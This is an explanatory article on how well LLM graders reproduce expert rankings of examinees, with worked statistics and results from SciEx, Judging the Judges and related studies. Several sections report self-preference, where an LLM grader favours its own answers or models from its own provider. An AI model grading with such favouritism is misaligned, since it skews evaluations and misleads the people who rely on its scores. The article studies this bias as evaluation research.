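# Whether LLM graders rank examinees as experts do

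## What it means for a grader to preserve a ranking

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade an exam answer when given the question, the answer and usually a marking scheme. A model used this way is called an LLM grader, though many papers call it a "judge". LLM graders mark students' work. They also mark the output of other AI systems, because a developer who compares dozens of systems on hundreds of open-ended questions can seldom pay experts to read every answer. The examinee is the student or AI system that wrote the answers.

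People need to check an LLM grader against an expert before relying on it in place of one. A popular check compares only the rankings. If both graders put the examinees in the same order, the LLM grader counts as a fair substitute, even if its marks for particular answers look odd. That reasoning is sound for some purposes but badly wrong for others.

### The basic test

An expert and an LLM grade the same answers without seeing each other's grades. A researcher then calculates each examinee's average grade from each grader, ranks the examinees from highest to lowest average for each grader, and compares the two rankings. The expert's ranking is the reference.

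Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) formalize the procedure in *JuStRank*. With K questions and L examinees, a grader fills a K-by-L grid of grades. An aggregation rule turns the grid into one number per examinee, and sorting those numbers yields the ranking. The rule is usually the mean, but they also tried the median, the share of comparisons an examinee wins, and the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. They ranked 63 AI systems on 500 prompts, and their best automatic grader reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83 against the reference ranking, where 1 means identical orders. Unlike the basic test, theirs took its reference ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, and those votes were on a separate set of conversations. A mismatch could therefore come from the grader, the voters or the change of prompts.

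Whether an LLM grader agrees with humans can depend on which humans rated the work, so a claim of agreement needs to specify them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM grader with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the LLM grader's did, so carelessness among the crowdworkers does not explain the difference.

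### Order, level and single grades

Two graders can agree in three ways. They agree on single grades when they give each answer the same grade, on levels when they give each examinee the same average, and on order when their averages rank the examinees the same way.

If an LLM gives every answer the same grade as the expert does, each examinee's average will also match, and so will the order of the examinees. The averages can also match when the single grades don't. If the expert gives an examinee's two answers 8 and 4, and the LLM gives them 4 and 8, both averages are 6, though each of the LLM's grades is off by four points. Similarly, the order can match when the averages don't. If the LLM grades every answer two points lower than the expert does, every average is two points too low, but the examinees stay in the same order.

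Gera and colleagues point out that a grader that is very good at judging single answers can still rank examinees badly, and a mediocre one can rank them well, because the ranking depends on how the grader's errors are distributed among examinees. Suppose ten examinees give 100 answers each, and every answer is either right or wrong. A grader that makes only 20 mistakes, all in favour of one examinee, raises that examinee's score by 20 percentage points, which can change the order. A grader that rejects exactly one in five of each examinee's correct answers makes far more mistakes, but it preserves the order because it multiplies every score by 0.8.

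Severity is a grader's tendency to mark every examinee too low or too high by the same amount, which shifts the scores without changing the ranking. Examinee-specific bias is a systematic error for or against one examinee, and it can change the ranking. Averaging over many answers reduces random noise but removes neither of these systematic errors.

What a user needs depends on the decision:

- Choosing the best of several models takes the order, and really only the top of it. Asking whether the best model is worth twice the price also takes the gap, meaning the difference between two examinees' average scores under the reference grading.
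- Publishing a score, such as "this system answers 71% of the questions correctly", takes the level.
- Passing or failing a student takes the level too, at least near the pass mark. If the result hangs on one essay with one grade, there is no averaging to help, and single-grade agreement is what counts.

The same distinction applies to psychologists who collect ratings. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that if raters order faces consistently, differences in their generosity may matter little to a researcher who wants the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces. A researcher who wants every face above a fixed score needs raters who agree on the scores themselves. A pass mark is a fixed score of this kind. An exam board could lower it to offset a severe LLM grader, but to know how severe the grader is, the board would need an expert's grades on at least a sample of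 the scripts.

### Measures of order

Kendall's tau works on pairs of examinees. A pair is concordant if both graders put the same examinee ahead, and discordant, or a swap, if they put different ones ahead. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is calculated over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n examinees. It is the share of pairs that the graders order alike minus the share they order oppositely, so it runs from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for identical orders. A tau of 0.8 means that the graders order 90% of pairs alike, not 80%.

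Two examinees with equal averages are neither concordant nor discordant. A variant called tau-b corrects for such ties, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, use it to compare LLM graders with experts:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

T₁ counts the pairs that only the LLM grader ties, and T₂ counts the pairs that only the expert ties. If the two graders order nine of ten pairs alike and only the LLM ties the tenth, tau-b is 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95.

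Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between an examinee's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because rho squares d, large displacements lower it disproportionately. Suppose the expert's order is A, B, C, D, E. One grader produces B, C, D, E, A, which moves the best examinee to last place. Another produces C, B, A, E, D. Each grader reverses four of the expert's ten pairs, so tau is 0.2 for both, but rho is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

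Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. With x for the expert's scores, y for the LLM's, and bars for their means,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Subtracting the means removes any constant shift, and the denominator removes any stretching of the scale, so r measures the strength of the straight-line relation rather than agreement in order. It can stay near 1 when examinees with similar scores change places, and one examinee far below the rest can keep it high even if the other examinees' scores are only weakly related. Researchers also compute all three coefficients over single answers instead of examinees' averages, so a report should specify which unit its correlation uses.

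### Measures of agreement on grades

Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between two graders' grades, Σ|x − y| / n, in the same units as the grades. Researchers can compute it over single answers or over examinees' averages. When every examinee answers the same number of questions, the error over averages is never larger than the error over answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example, where one grader gave 8 and 4 and the other gave 4 and 8, the error is four points over the answers and zero over the average.

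The simplest measure for grades in fixed categories is the share of exact matches, but it misleads when one grade dominates. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of 1,600 summaries. A grader that always gave 5 would therefore match the experts 86% of the time, but it couldn't rank any summary above another. Two LLM graders, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, matched the experts on only 13% and 25% of the summaries, and usually marked lower when they disagreed. Yet their unrounded scores had a tau-b of 0.25 and 0.30 with the expert ratings.

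Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of exact matches, and Pₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. For the constant grader both are 86%, and kappa is zero. Plain kappa still treats a near miss as harshly as a gross one. Weighted kappa gives each combination of two grades a penalty w that grows with their distance:

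κ(weighted) = 1 − Σwo / Σwe

where o is the observed share of answers with that combination and e the share expected by chance. Linear weights use the distance, quadratic weights its square.

The intraclass correlation splits the variation in grades into differences between items (an item is one graded answer to one question), differences in severity between graders, and a residual. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the absolute-agreement form for a single grader:

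ICC = (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E))

I, R and E are the mean squares, or estimates of variation, for items, graders and residual, with n items and k graders. The term with R lowers the coefficient when graders differ in severity. A consistency form omits that term, so differences in severity don't lower it. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the coefficient and ask researchers to specify which one they used.

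Unlike mean absolute error, the intraclass correlation also depends on how much the items differ from one another. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared the average ratings of twelve graduate students with those of six LLMs on a scale from 0 to 5. For a sentence-similarity task, the mean absolute error was 10.2% of the scale and the intraclass correlation was 0.905. For open-ended chat answers, the error was smaller, at 8.5%, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.517. When most answers deserve similar grades, a small error is enough to obscure the differences among them.

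The choice of measure also affects how closely human graders appear to agree. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two experts gave the same grade on 13 of 20 ratings, or 65%. On the same 20 pairs of grades, linear weighted kappa was 0.69, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.83 and the intraclass correlation was 0.84. One expert marked 0.40 points higher on average.

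### A worked example

The table shows invented averages for five examinees, out of 100. The LLM grader scores them 12 points lower than the expert on average, and it reverses the order of C and D, whose expert averages are only two points apart.

| Examinee | Expert average | Expert rank | LLM average | LLM rank | LLM minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 68 | 1 | −12 |
| B | 72 | 2 | 60 | 2 | −12 |
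| C | 61 | 3 | 47 | 4 | −14 |
| D | 59 | 4 | 49 | 3 | −10 |
| E | 48 | 5 | 36 | 5 | −12 |

Nine of the ten pairs agree and one is swapped, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. C and D each move one rank, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Pearson's r is 606/610 = 0.993. The mean absolute error of the averages is 60/5 = 12 points.

The three correlations are high even though the error is more than a full grade band in many marking schemes. With a pass mark of 50, the expert passes four examinees and the LLM grader passes two. If there were no swap and the LLM took exactly 12 points off every expert score, tau, rho and r would all equal 1, but C and D would still fail. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation reflects the shift, and the consistency form does not. On these averages they are 0.68 and 0.99.

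Chen and colleagues describe two long AI-written reports that an LLM grader scored 9.26 and 8.85, while the human scores were 5.87 and 5.37. Both LLM grades are more than three points too high, but they put the reports in the same order as the human scores. These are hand-picked failures on different questions, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

An LLM grader's scores can correlate strongly with experts' scores without agreeing with them. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical example of a grader that marks 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, with a Pearson's r of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. They also tested 54 real graders on 1,994 answers, each scored by three experts. Thirty-six reached an r of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with the experts, by kappa, about as well as the experts agreed with one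 another, or better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, advises reading correlation and agreement separately.

The tau of 0.8 in the table also has to be read in light of the number of examinees. Each swap turns a concordant pair into a discordant one and lowers tau by 2 divided by the number of pairs. Five examinees form ten pairs, so tau moves in steps of 0.2. Without ties, it can't fall between 0.8 and 1, so requiring a tau of 0.9 means requiring a perfect match. Nine examinees form 36 pairs, and the step is 0.056. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares LLM graders' rankings of nine AI systems with a reference ranking from human votes. Two graders reached 0.889 and two others 0.667, a difference of only four pairs, because the first two each had two discordant pairs and the others six. The 63 systems in *JuStRank* form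 1,953 pairs, and the step is about 0.001.

Tau also does not depend on the size of the gap between two examinees' scores. Swapping A and B, who are eight points apart, would have lowered tau exactly as much as swapping C and D. The expert's two-point gap between C and D might vanish with a different set of questions, in which case the LLM grader's one swap is not evidence that it misjudged who is better.

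## University exams: seven language models and one swapped pair

*SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of LLM graders against university lecturers. Seven language models took ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, and the lecturers and three LLM graders each graded the answers. The LLM graders' ranking differed from the lecturers' in the order of only one of the 21 pairs of examinees. Newer models have since superseded all of those involved, but the published averages are detailed enough to work out why only that pair swapped.

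### The exams and the graders

The exams date from 2022 to 2024 and cover subjects such as databases, computer graphics and algorithms. They contain 154 different questions, 33 of which involve images. Many of the questions require a written explanation, a database query or a proof. The lecturers, who had generally written the questions, graded the models' answers as they would a student's, without seeing the models' names. An exam grade is the percentage of available points earned. The best examinee, Claude 3 Opus, averaged 59.4%, and the students who took the same exams averaged 45.3%.

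The LLM graders were GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that accepts images), Llama 3 and Mixtral. The grading prompt described the model as a university professor and included the question, the examinee's answer, the maximum score and, in half of the settings, a correct answer (the reference answer). The model had to give its reasoning and then a grade between zero and the maximum. The lecturers provided reference answers for 120 of the 154 questions.

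Some prompts also contained one or two example grades, each made up of a question, an answer and the lecturer's grade for it. Dinh and colleagues took the examples from three places:

- another examinee's answer to the same question
- an answer to a different question in the same exam
- an answer from a different exam

Each grader worked under fourteen settings, with zero, one or two examples and with or without a reference answer. The closest examples were not always the most useful. When the prompt had one example, which answered the same question, and no reference answer, GPT-4V and Mixtral repeated the example's grade 25% of the time and Llama 3 repeated it 13% of the time. Mixtral was also far too generous. With neither examples nor a reference answer, it gave full marks to 67.6% of the answers, and the lecturers had given full marks to only 18% of those.

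GPT-4V was the best grader. Its exam grades had a Pearson's r of 0.948 with the lecturers' when the prompt included a reference answer and one example from a different exam. In its other thirteen settings, r ranged from 0.886 to 0.938. Because 0.948 is the highest of fourteen results on the same exams, r would probably be slightly lower on new exams. Llama 3's highest r was 0.883, and Mixtral's was 0.620.

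### One swap in 21 pairs

The table shows each examinee's average exam grade from the lecturers and from GPT-4V, which was also an examinee. The last column is GPT-4V's error, meaning its average minus the lecturers'.

| Examinee | Lecturers' average (%) | Rank | GPT-4V's average (%) | Rank | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 59.4 | 1 | 57.7 | 1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4V | 58.2 | 2 | 56.2 | 2 | −2.0 |
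| Mixtral | 41.1 | 3 | 38.2 | 4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen | 35.4 | 4 | 42.0 | 3 | +6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8 | 5 | 38.0 | 5 | +5.2 |
| Mistral | 25.9 | 6 | 24.6 | 6 | −1.3 |
| Llava | 21.5 | 7 | 24.2 | 7 | +2.7 |

Only Mixtral and Qwen change places. Seven examinees form 21 pairs, of which 20 are concordant and one is discordant, so

τ = (20 − 1) / 21 = 19/21 = 0.905

Mixtral and Qwen each move by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and

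ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (7 × 48) = 0.964

The averages are also fairly close, with a mean absolute error of 3.2 points. Both graders put Claude and GPT-4V above the student average and the other five models below it.

### When a pair changes places

Whether a swap happens depends on two quantities: the gap between the examinees and the difference between the grader's errors on them. Let A be the examinee with the higher expert average and B the one with the lower. Write x for the expert's averages, y for the LLM grader's and e for the errors, so that y = x + e. Then

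y(A) − y(B) = [x(A) − x(B)] − [e(B) − e(A)]

The first bracket is the gap. The second is the amount by which the grader's errors favour the weaker examinee. B overtakes A exactly when the second bracket is larger than the first:

e(B) − e(A) > x(A) − x(B)

Severity adds the same amount to both errors, so it drops out.

The next table applies the condition to the six closest pairs in *SciEx*. A negative error difference means the errors favoured the stronger examinee.

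| Stronger / weaker examinee | Gap | Error difference favouring the weaker | Stronger examinee's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude / GPT-4V | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen / GPT-3.5 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 4.0 |
| Mistral / Llava | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral / Qwen | 5.7 | 9.5 | −3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 / Mistral | 6.9 | −6.5 | 13.4 |
| Mixtral / GPT-3.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 0.2 |

GPT-4V marked Mixtral 2.9 points too low and Qwen 6.6 points too high. The combined 9.5-point shift was larger than Mixtral's 5.7-point lead, so the two swapped places. GPT-3.5 also gained 8.1 points on Mixtral, but it had trailed by 8.3 and so stayed 0.2 points behind.

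Claude and GPT-4V are the closest pair, only 1.2 points apart, but they keep their order because the grader marked both about two points too low. Qwen and GPT-3.5 also keep their order, even though the grader's errors on them were among its largest, because it overmarked both by similar amounts. A smaller gap makes a swap easier, since a smaller difference in errors is enough to cause one, but three pairs are closer than Mixtral and Qwen and none of them swaps.

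The table also shows that small changes in the grades can lower tau considerably. If GPT-4V had given GPT-3.5 another 0.3 points, there would have been two swapped pairs instead of one, and tau would have been 0.810 (17/21) instead of 0.905. If it had also given Llava another 0.5 points, there would have been three, and tau would have been 0.714. Neither change would have made much difference to the accuracy of the grades.

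GPT-4V's errors could not have reversed the other fifteen pairs, because each has a gap of at least 9.5 points and no two of the errors differ by more than that. Much of the agreement in order therefore comes from the choice of examinees. The lecturers put Claude and GPT-4V at least 17 points ahead of everyone else, so even a rather uneven grader would place them on top. Errors of this size could have reversed six pairs and did reverse one, which gives a tau of 0.667 for those six pairs alone.

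Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a stricter condition guarantees the whole order. With enough data, a ranking will be correct if the systematic error on every examinee is smaller than half of the smallest gap. This follows from the swap condition, because two errors that are each below half the gap can't differ by the whole gap. In *SciEx* the smallest gap is 1.2 points, so every error would have to be below 0.6. All seven errors exceed that limit, since the smallest is 1.3. Only one pair swaps, however, because the limit is set for the worst case, in which the errors on the closest pair have opposite signs.

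Gera and colleagues, in their larger test of rankings, also found that graders whose errors were more uneven across examinees tended to produce worse rankings. They measured a grader's bias towards an examinee as the average difference between the examinee's win rate under the grader and its win rate in human votes. Across the graders, the variation in this bias between examinees had a correlation of −0.56 with ranking quality.

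### Whole exams and single questions

The correlation of 0.948 was calculated from 70 exam grades, one for each model on each exam. In the same setting, the correlation on single questions was only 0.701 for questions without images and 0.749 for questions with them. The exam correlation is higher mainly because errors on single answers partly cancel when the points are added up.

Sandan (2025), in *Competitive LLM Assessment*, a bachelor's thesis from the same institute, warns that the exam-level figure can mislead people into thinking the grader marks single answers much as an expert does. The best setting for single answers can also differ from the best setting for whole exams. GPT-4V had its highest correlation on text-only questions, 0.727, when given a reference answer and two examples from the same exam. On whole exams, its correlation in that setting was 0.888, its second-lowest,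 perhaps because it did badly on the questions with images.

A follow-up with newer graders shows that adding up the points does not always raise agreement with experts so much. Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, regraded the *SciEx* answers with three Llama models, without reference answers or example grades. The correlation for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, rose only from 0.615 on single questions to 0.667 on whole exams. Under the same conditions, GPT-4V's correlation had risen from 0.607 on text-only questions to 0.911 on exams. The comparison is not exact, because Llama 3.1 can't process images. Still, the large difference on exams, despite similar agreement on single answers, is what one would expect if more of Llama's errors within an exam ran in the same direction.

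Sandan and colleagues also counted how often the grader picked the better of two exams. Llama 3.1 70B did so 69.5% of the time, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.39 if there are no ties. A model with one billion parameters did so 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

They then tried a knockout tournament. The grader scores two answers to a question side by side, and the higher-scoring answer goes on to meet another winner. Each answer's final grade is the average of all the scores it received. When the grader saw each pair in both orders, Llama 3.1 70B picked the better exam 76.7% of the time. However, when the model graded answers one at a time, it gave an average of 2.65 points on easy questions, about twice the lecturers' average of 1.33, according to the thesis.

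### GPT-4V as a grader of itself and Claude

When GPT-4V graded without reference answers, it always ranked itself above Claude, whereas the lecturers ranked Claude higher. Claude is ahead in the first table, so the averages there must come from a setting with reference answers.

Self-preference may explain the reversal, since LLM graders can favour their own answers, as *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* notes. But the reversal by itself is weak evidence of this, because Claude's lead was only 1.2 points and a small difference in errors of any kind would reverse it. The lecturers' own order also depends on the questions, and on the English questions without images they gave GPT-4V 70.8% and Claude 69.2%. Gera and colleagues found self-preference in only some of the graders they tested.

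Dinh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the grader had trouble because Claude was the better examinee. Dorner and colleagues show how this can happen in an extreme case. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 70. One examinee is right on those 70 and 10 more, and another on those 70 and 20 more, so their true scores are 80 and 90. But the grader counts every correct answer that differs from its own as a mistake, so it gives them 90 and 80. When examinees are right wherever the grader is right, this method reverses their order completely.

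A less extreme version occurs with real models. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. Those answers were 79% correct, but the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one.

A reference answer helps because the grader no longer has to solve the problem itself. In *SciEx*, adding one to a prompt without examples raised GPT-4V's correlation on text-only questions from 0.607 to 0.696, and Llama 3's from 0.452 to 0.603. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation more directly in *No Free Labels*. They collected human judgements of whether 1,200 model answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions were correct, and separated the questions a grader could answer from those it couldn't. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with the human judgements was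 0.21 without a reference answer, 0.24 with one it had written itself and 0.67 with one written by a person. The human-written references also reduced self-preference.

With the Llama graders in Sandan's thesis, however, reference answers lowered the average correlation on single questions from 0.461 to 0.406, and for the 70B model from 0.616 to 0.452. A reference can fail because the grader doesn't follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and supplied candidate answers to match. Many graders disregarded the reference and relied on their training, even when the prompt was changed to prevent this. Graders could also disregard a lecturer's reference answer if it conflicts with their training, for instance because the course uses its own definitions.

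Dinh and colleagues found that GPT-4V also did worst on Claude at the level of single answers. The correlation between its scores and the lecturers' was 0.482 on Claude's answers, 0.612 on its own and 0.812 on Llava's. Yet its average for Claude was only 1.7 points off. For Qwen the correlation was higher, at 0.736, but the average was 6.6 points too high, the largest error for any examinee. To find the examinee whose rank is at risk, one therefore has to look at the error in the average rather than the correlation on single answers.

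It is also unclear whether strong examinees are harder to grade in general. Sandan's thesis describes the pattern with the Llama graders as similar to the one in *SciEx*, but its figures show the opposite. In the knockout tournament, Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of about 0.85 on Claude's answers and 0.33 on Llava's.

### Limits of the evidence

With only seven examinees, each swapped pair changes tau by 0.095, and the published table of averages covers only the best of the three graders. It is unclear whether the lecturers' 5.7-point gap between Mixtral and Qwen would hold on other exams. Each answer also received only one expert score, so there is no measure of agreement between lecturers to compare with the 0.948.

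The lecturers knew they were grading language models. Students' answers are usually handwritten, and the models' answers tended to be longer and sometimes repeated the question. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the grades. A bias shared by all seven models would mainly affect the comparison with students, since it would not change the models' order.

Dinh and colleagues want to score new models this way when no lecturer is available, and they do not propose it for grading students. An average over ten exams is a reasonable basis for scoring a model, but a student usually needs a grade for one exam.

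## Short factual answers: how a lenient grader can keep the order

GPT-4V's averages in *SciEx* were close to the lecturers', but much less accurate graders can also keep the order. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer. The rule marked nine language models about 15 points too low on average, but it swapped only one of the 36 pairs of models. The LLM graders that agreed best with people on individual answers swapped two pairs each.

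### The trivia test

The nine models answered the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. They were GPT-4 Turbo and two versions each of Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2: a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which is further trained to follow instructions. Every question has a list of acceptable answers, such as "Sunil Gavaskar" and "SM Gavaskar". Eleven LLM graders saw the question, the list and the response, and marked the response "correct" or "incorrect". Newer models have replaced all of these models.

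Thakur and colleagues also used two rules that only compare text. The exact-match rule accepts a response that is identical to a listed answer, and the contains rule accepts any response that includes one.

They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about whether such answers are right. Three people graded the same 1,200 responses, and their individual grades matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so one person graded each of the remaining responses.

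The measure of agreement on single answers was Scott's pi. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but a different chance level:

Pₑ = q² + (1 − q)²

Here q is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two graders. Kappa uses each grader's own share instead, so a difference in leniency lowers pi more than it lowers kappa. The three people had a pi of 0.96 with their majority verdict.

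The next table shows the percentage of responses that people and four of the graders accepted.

| Examinee | People | Contains rule | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 70.00 | 96.25 | 90.00 | 92.25 |
| Llama 2 70B base | 83.75 | 68.00 | 90.50 | 82.50 | 85.00 |
| Llama 2 13B base | 72.75 | 60.00 | 80.75 | 71.50 | 74.25 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 72.25 | 59.50 | 82.50 | 73.00 | 74.00 |
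| Mistral 7B base | 71.75 | 57.25 | 80.25 | 69.75 | 72.25 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 62.50 | 50.75 | 72.50 | 60.50 | 62.00 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 60.75 | 44.00 | 72.00 | 56.50 | 60.50 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.50 | 46.25 | 74.75 | 59.00 | 64.75 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56.00 | 39.00 | 69.00 | 54.50 | 55.50 |

The table below shows the errors and rankings that result from these scores. It also includes Llama 3 70B, which ranked the nine examinees in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo did.

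| Grader | Scott's pi | Mean absolute error (points) | Largest error (points) | Swapped pairs | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains rule | 0.64 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 1.9 | 4.25 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 1.7 | 8.25 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 10.1 | 18.25 | 3 | 0.93 |

Thakur and colleagues report that the best graders' scores differed from the human scores by up to five points, but the two large Llama graders scored Llama 2 13B chat 7.5 and 8.25 points above the human scores.

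The published values of rho also differ from those in the table. They are 0.99 for the contains rule, 0.98 for both Mistral 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, 0.94 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B. Each is an average over five random selections of six examinees. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B produced the same order, so the difference between their values must come from the selections. The contains rule ranked these examinees about as well as much more accurate graders did, though the differences are too small to establish which grader ranks best.

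Some of the swaps also mean little. People put Llama 2 13B base only half a point ahead of Llama 2 70B chat, a difference of two questions out of 400. The position of Llama 2 13B chat is harder to dismiss, since all five graders put it above Mistral 7B chat, which people had placed 4.25 points ahead of it. It is unclear why they did.

### Why the contains rule kept the order

The contains rule is strict because it rejects a correct response whose wording differs from every listed answer. For six of the nine examinees, its score was between 80% and 82% of the human score, so those six kept their order.

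The rule lowered the other three examinees' scores more, to 77% of the human score for GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for Mistral 7B chat and 70% for Llama 2 7B chat. GPT-4 Turbo had a large enough lead to stay ahead, but Mistral 7B chat fell behind Llama 2 13B chat, which kept 82% of its human score.

The exact-match rule's strictness varied more between models, so it swapped the order of seven pairs. It scored the base models 12 to 20 points lower than people did, and the other five models 32 to 56 points lower. People accepted 56.5% of the responses from Llama 2 13B chat, but the rule accepted only 0.25%, probably because that model rarely gave a bare answer.

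### The formula for right-or-wrong grading

A lenient grader can keep the order for a similar reason. Suppose a grader accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. An examinee with true accuracy p gives a share p of correct answers and a share 1 − p of wrong ones, so its expected score is

s = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

If t is larger than f, the score rises with p, so a more accurate examinee always gets a higher score. The gap between two examinees' scores shrinks to t − f times the gap in their accuracy.

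Take a grader with t = 0.95 and f = 0.30, which accepts almost a third of all wrong answers. Examinees with true accuracies of 60% and 62% get

0.30 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 69.0%

0.30 + 0.62 × 0.65 = 70.3%

Both scores are more than eight points too high, and the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 1.3, but the order is right. With a limited number of questions, chance can more easily reverse the smaller gap. If the two examinees' results are independent, telling 69.0% from 70.3% takes about twice as many questions as telling 60% from 62%.

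Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In medical terms, t is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. Lee and colleagues point out that the same grader can inflate some scores and deflate others. A grader with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 overrates examinees whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it, because weak examinees give more wrong answers for it to accept by mistake and strong ones give more correct answers for it to reject.

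Thakur and colleagues estimated how lenient their graders were with an equivalent model. They assumed that a grader judges an answer properly with probability P(c) and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P(+). Then

f = (1 − P(c)) × P(+)

t = P(c) + f

so P(c) is the same as t − f. For Mistral 7B they estimated P(c) at 0.70 and P(+) at 0.87, which gives t = 0.96 and f = 0.26. The formula then predicts that gaps shrink to 70% of their true size. A straight line fitted to Mistral 7B's nine scores against the human ones has a slope of 0.72, which is close. The estimates are rough, however, since the scores they predict are 3 to 9 points lower than the ones Mistral 7B gave.

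### When the error rates differ between examinees

The order is only safe if t and f are the same for every examinee. Suppose the grader above accepts 34% of the weaker examinee's wrong answers instead of 30%, and nothing else changes. The weaker examinee now scores

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 70.6%

which puts it ahead of the stronger one, at 70.3%. The grader's errors now favour the weaker examinee by 2.3 points, more than the true gap of 2. On a 400-question test, this takes only six or seven extra acceptances among the weaker examinee's 160 wrong answers.

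The rates can differ even if the grader favors no examinee, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Thakur and colleagues sorted the wrong answers in a sample from Llama 2 7B base by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" for the Tudor monarchs. Suppose one examinee's mistakes are 90% wrong names and 10% vague answers, and another's are 70% and 30%. GPT-4 Turbo would accept about 8% of the first examinee's wrong answers and 21% of the second's.

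Shared mistakes can have the same effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes graders that use their own answers as the key, so they accept a wrong answer if they would have given it too. Each grader inflated the scores of examinees less accurate than itself and deflated those of more accurate ones. That alone doesn't prove the error rates differed, since the formula predicts a similar pattern with equal rates. But the inflation was especially large for examinees from the grader's own provider, which suggests the grader accepted more of their wrong answers.

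*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which LLM graders reversed the order of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the questions used for the comparison and Qwen on 71.8%. Two LLM graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the reasoning in each response led to the correct answer, without seeing the response's final answer letter or a reference answer. They put Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 12.7 and 11.5 points.

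The main cause was a difference in t. Both graders rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct responses and less than 3% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning. Self-preference probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma 4 marked down a model from its own family.

Rearranging the formula gives a way to correct a score:

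p = (s − f) / (t − f)

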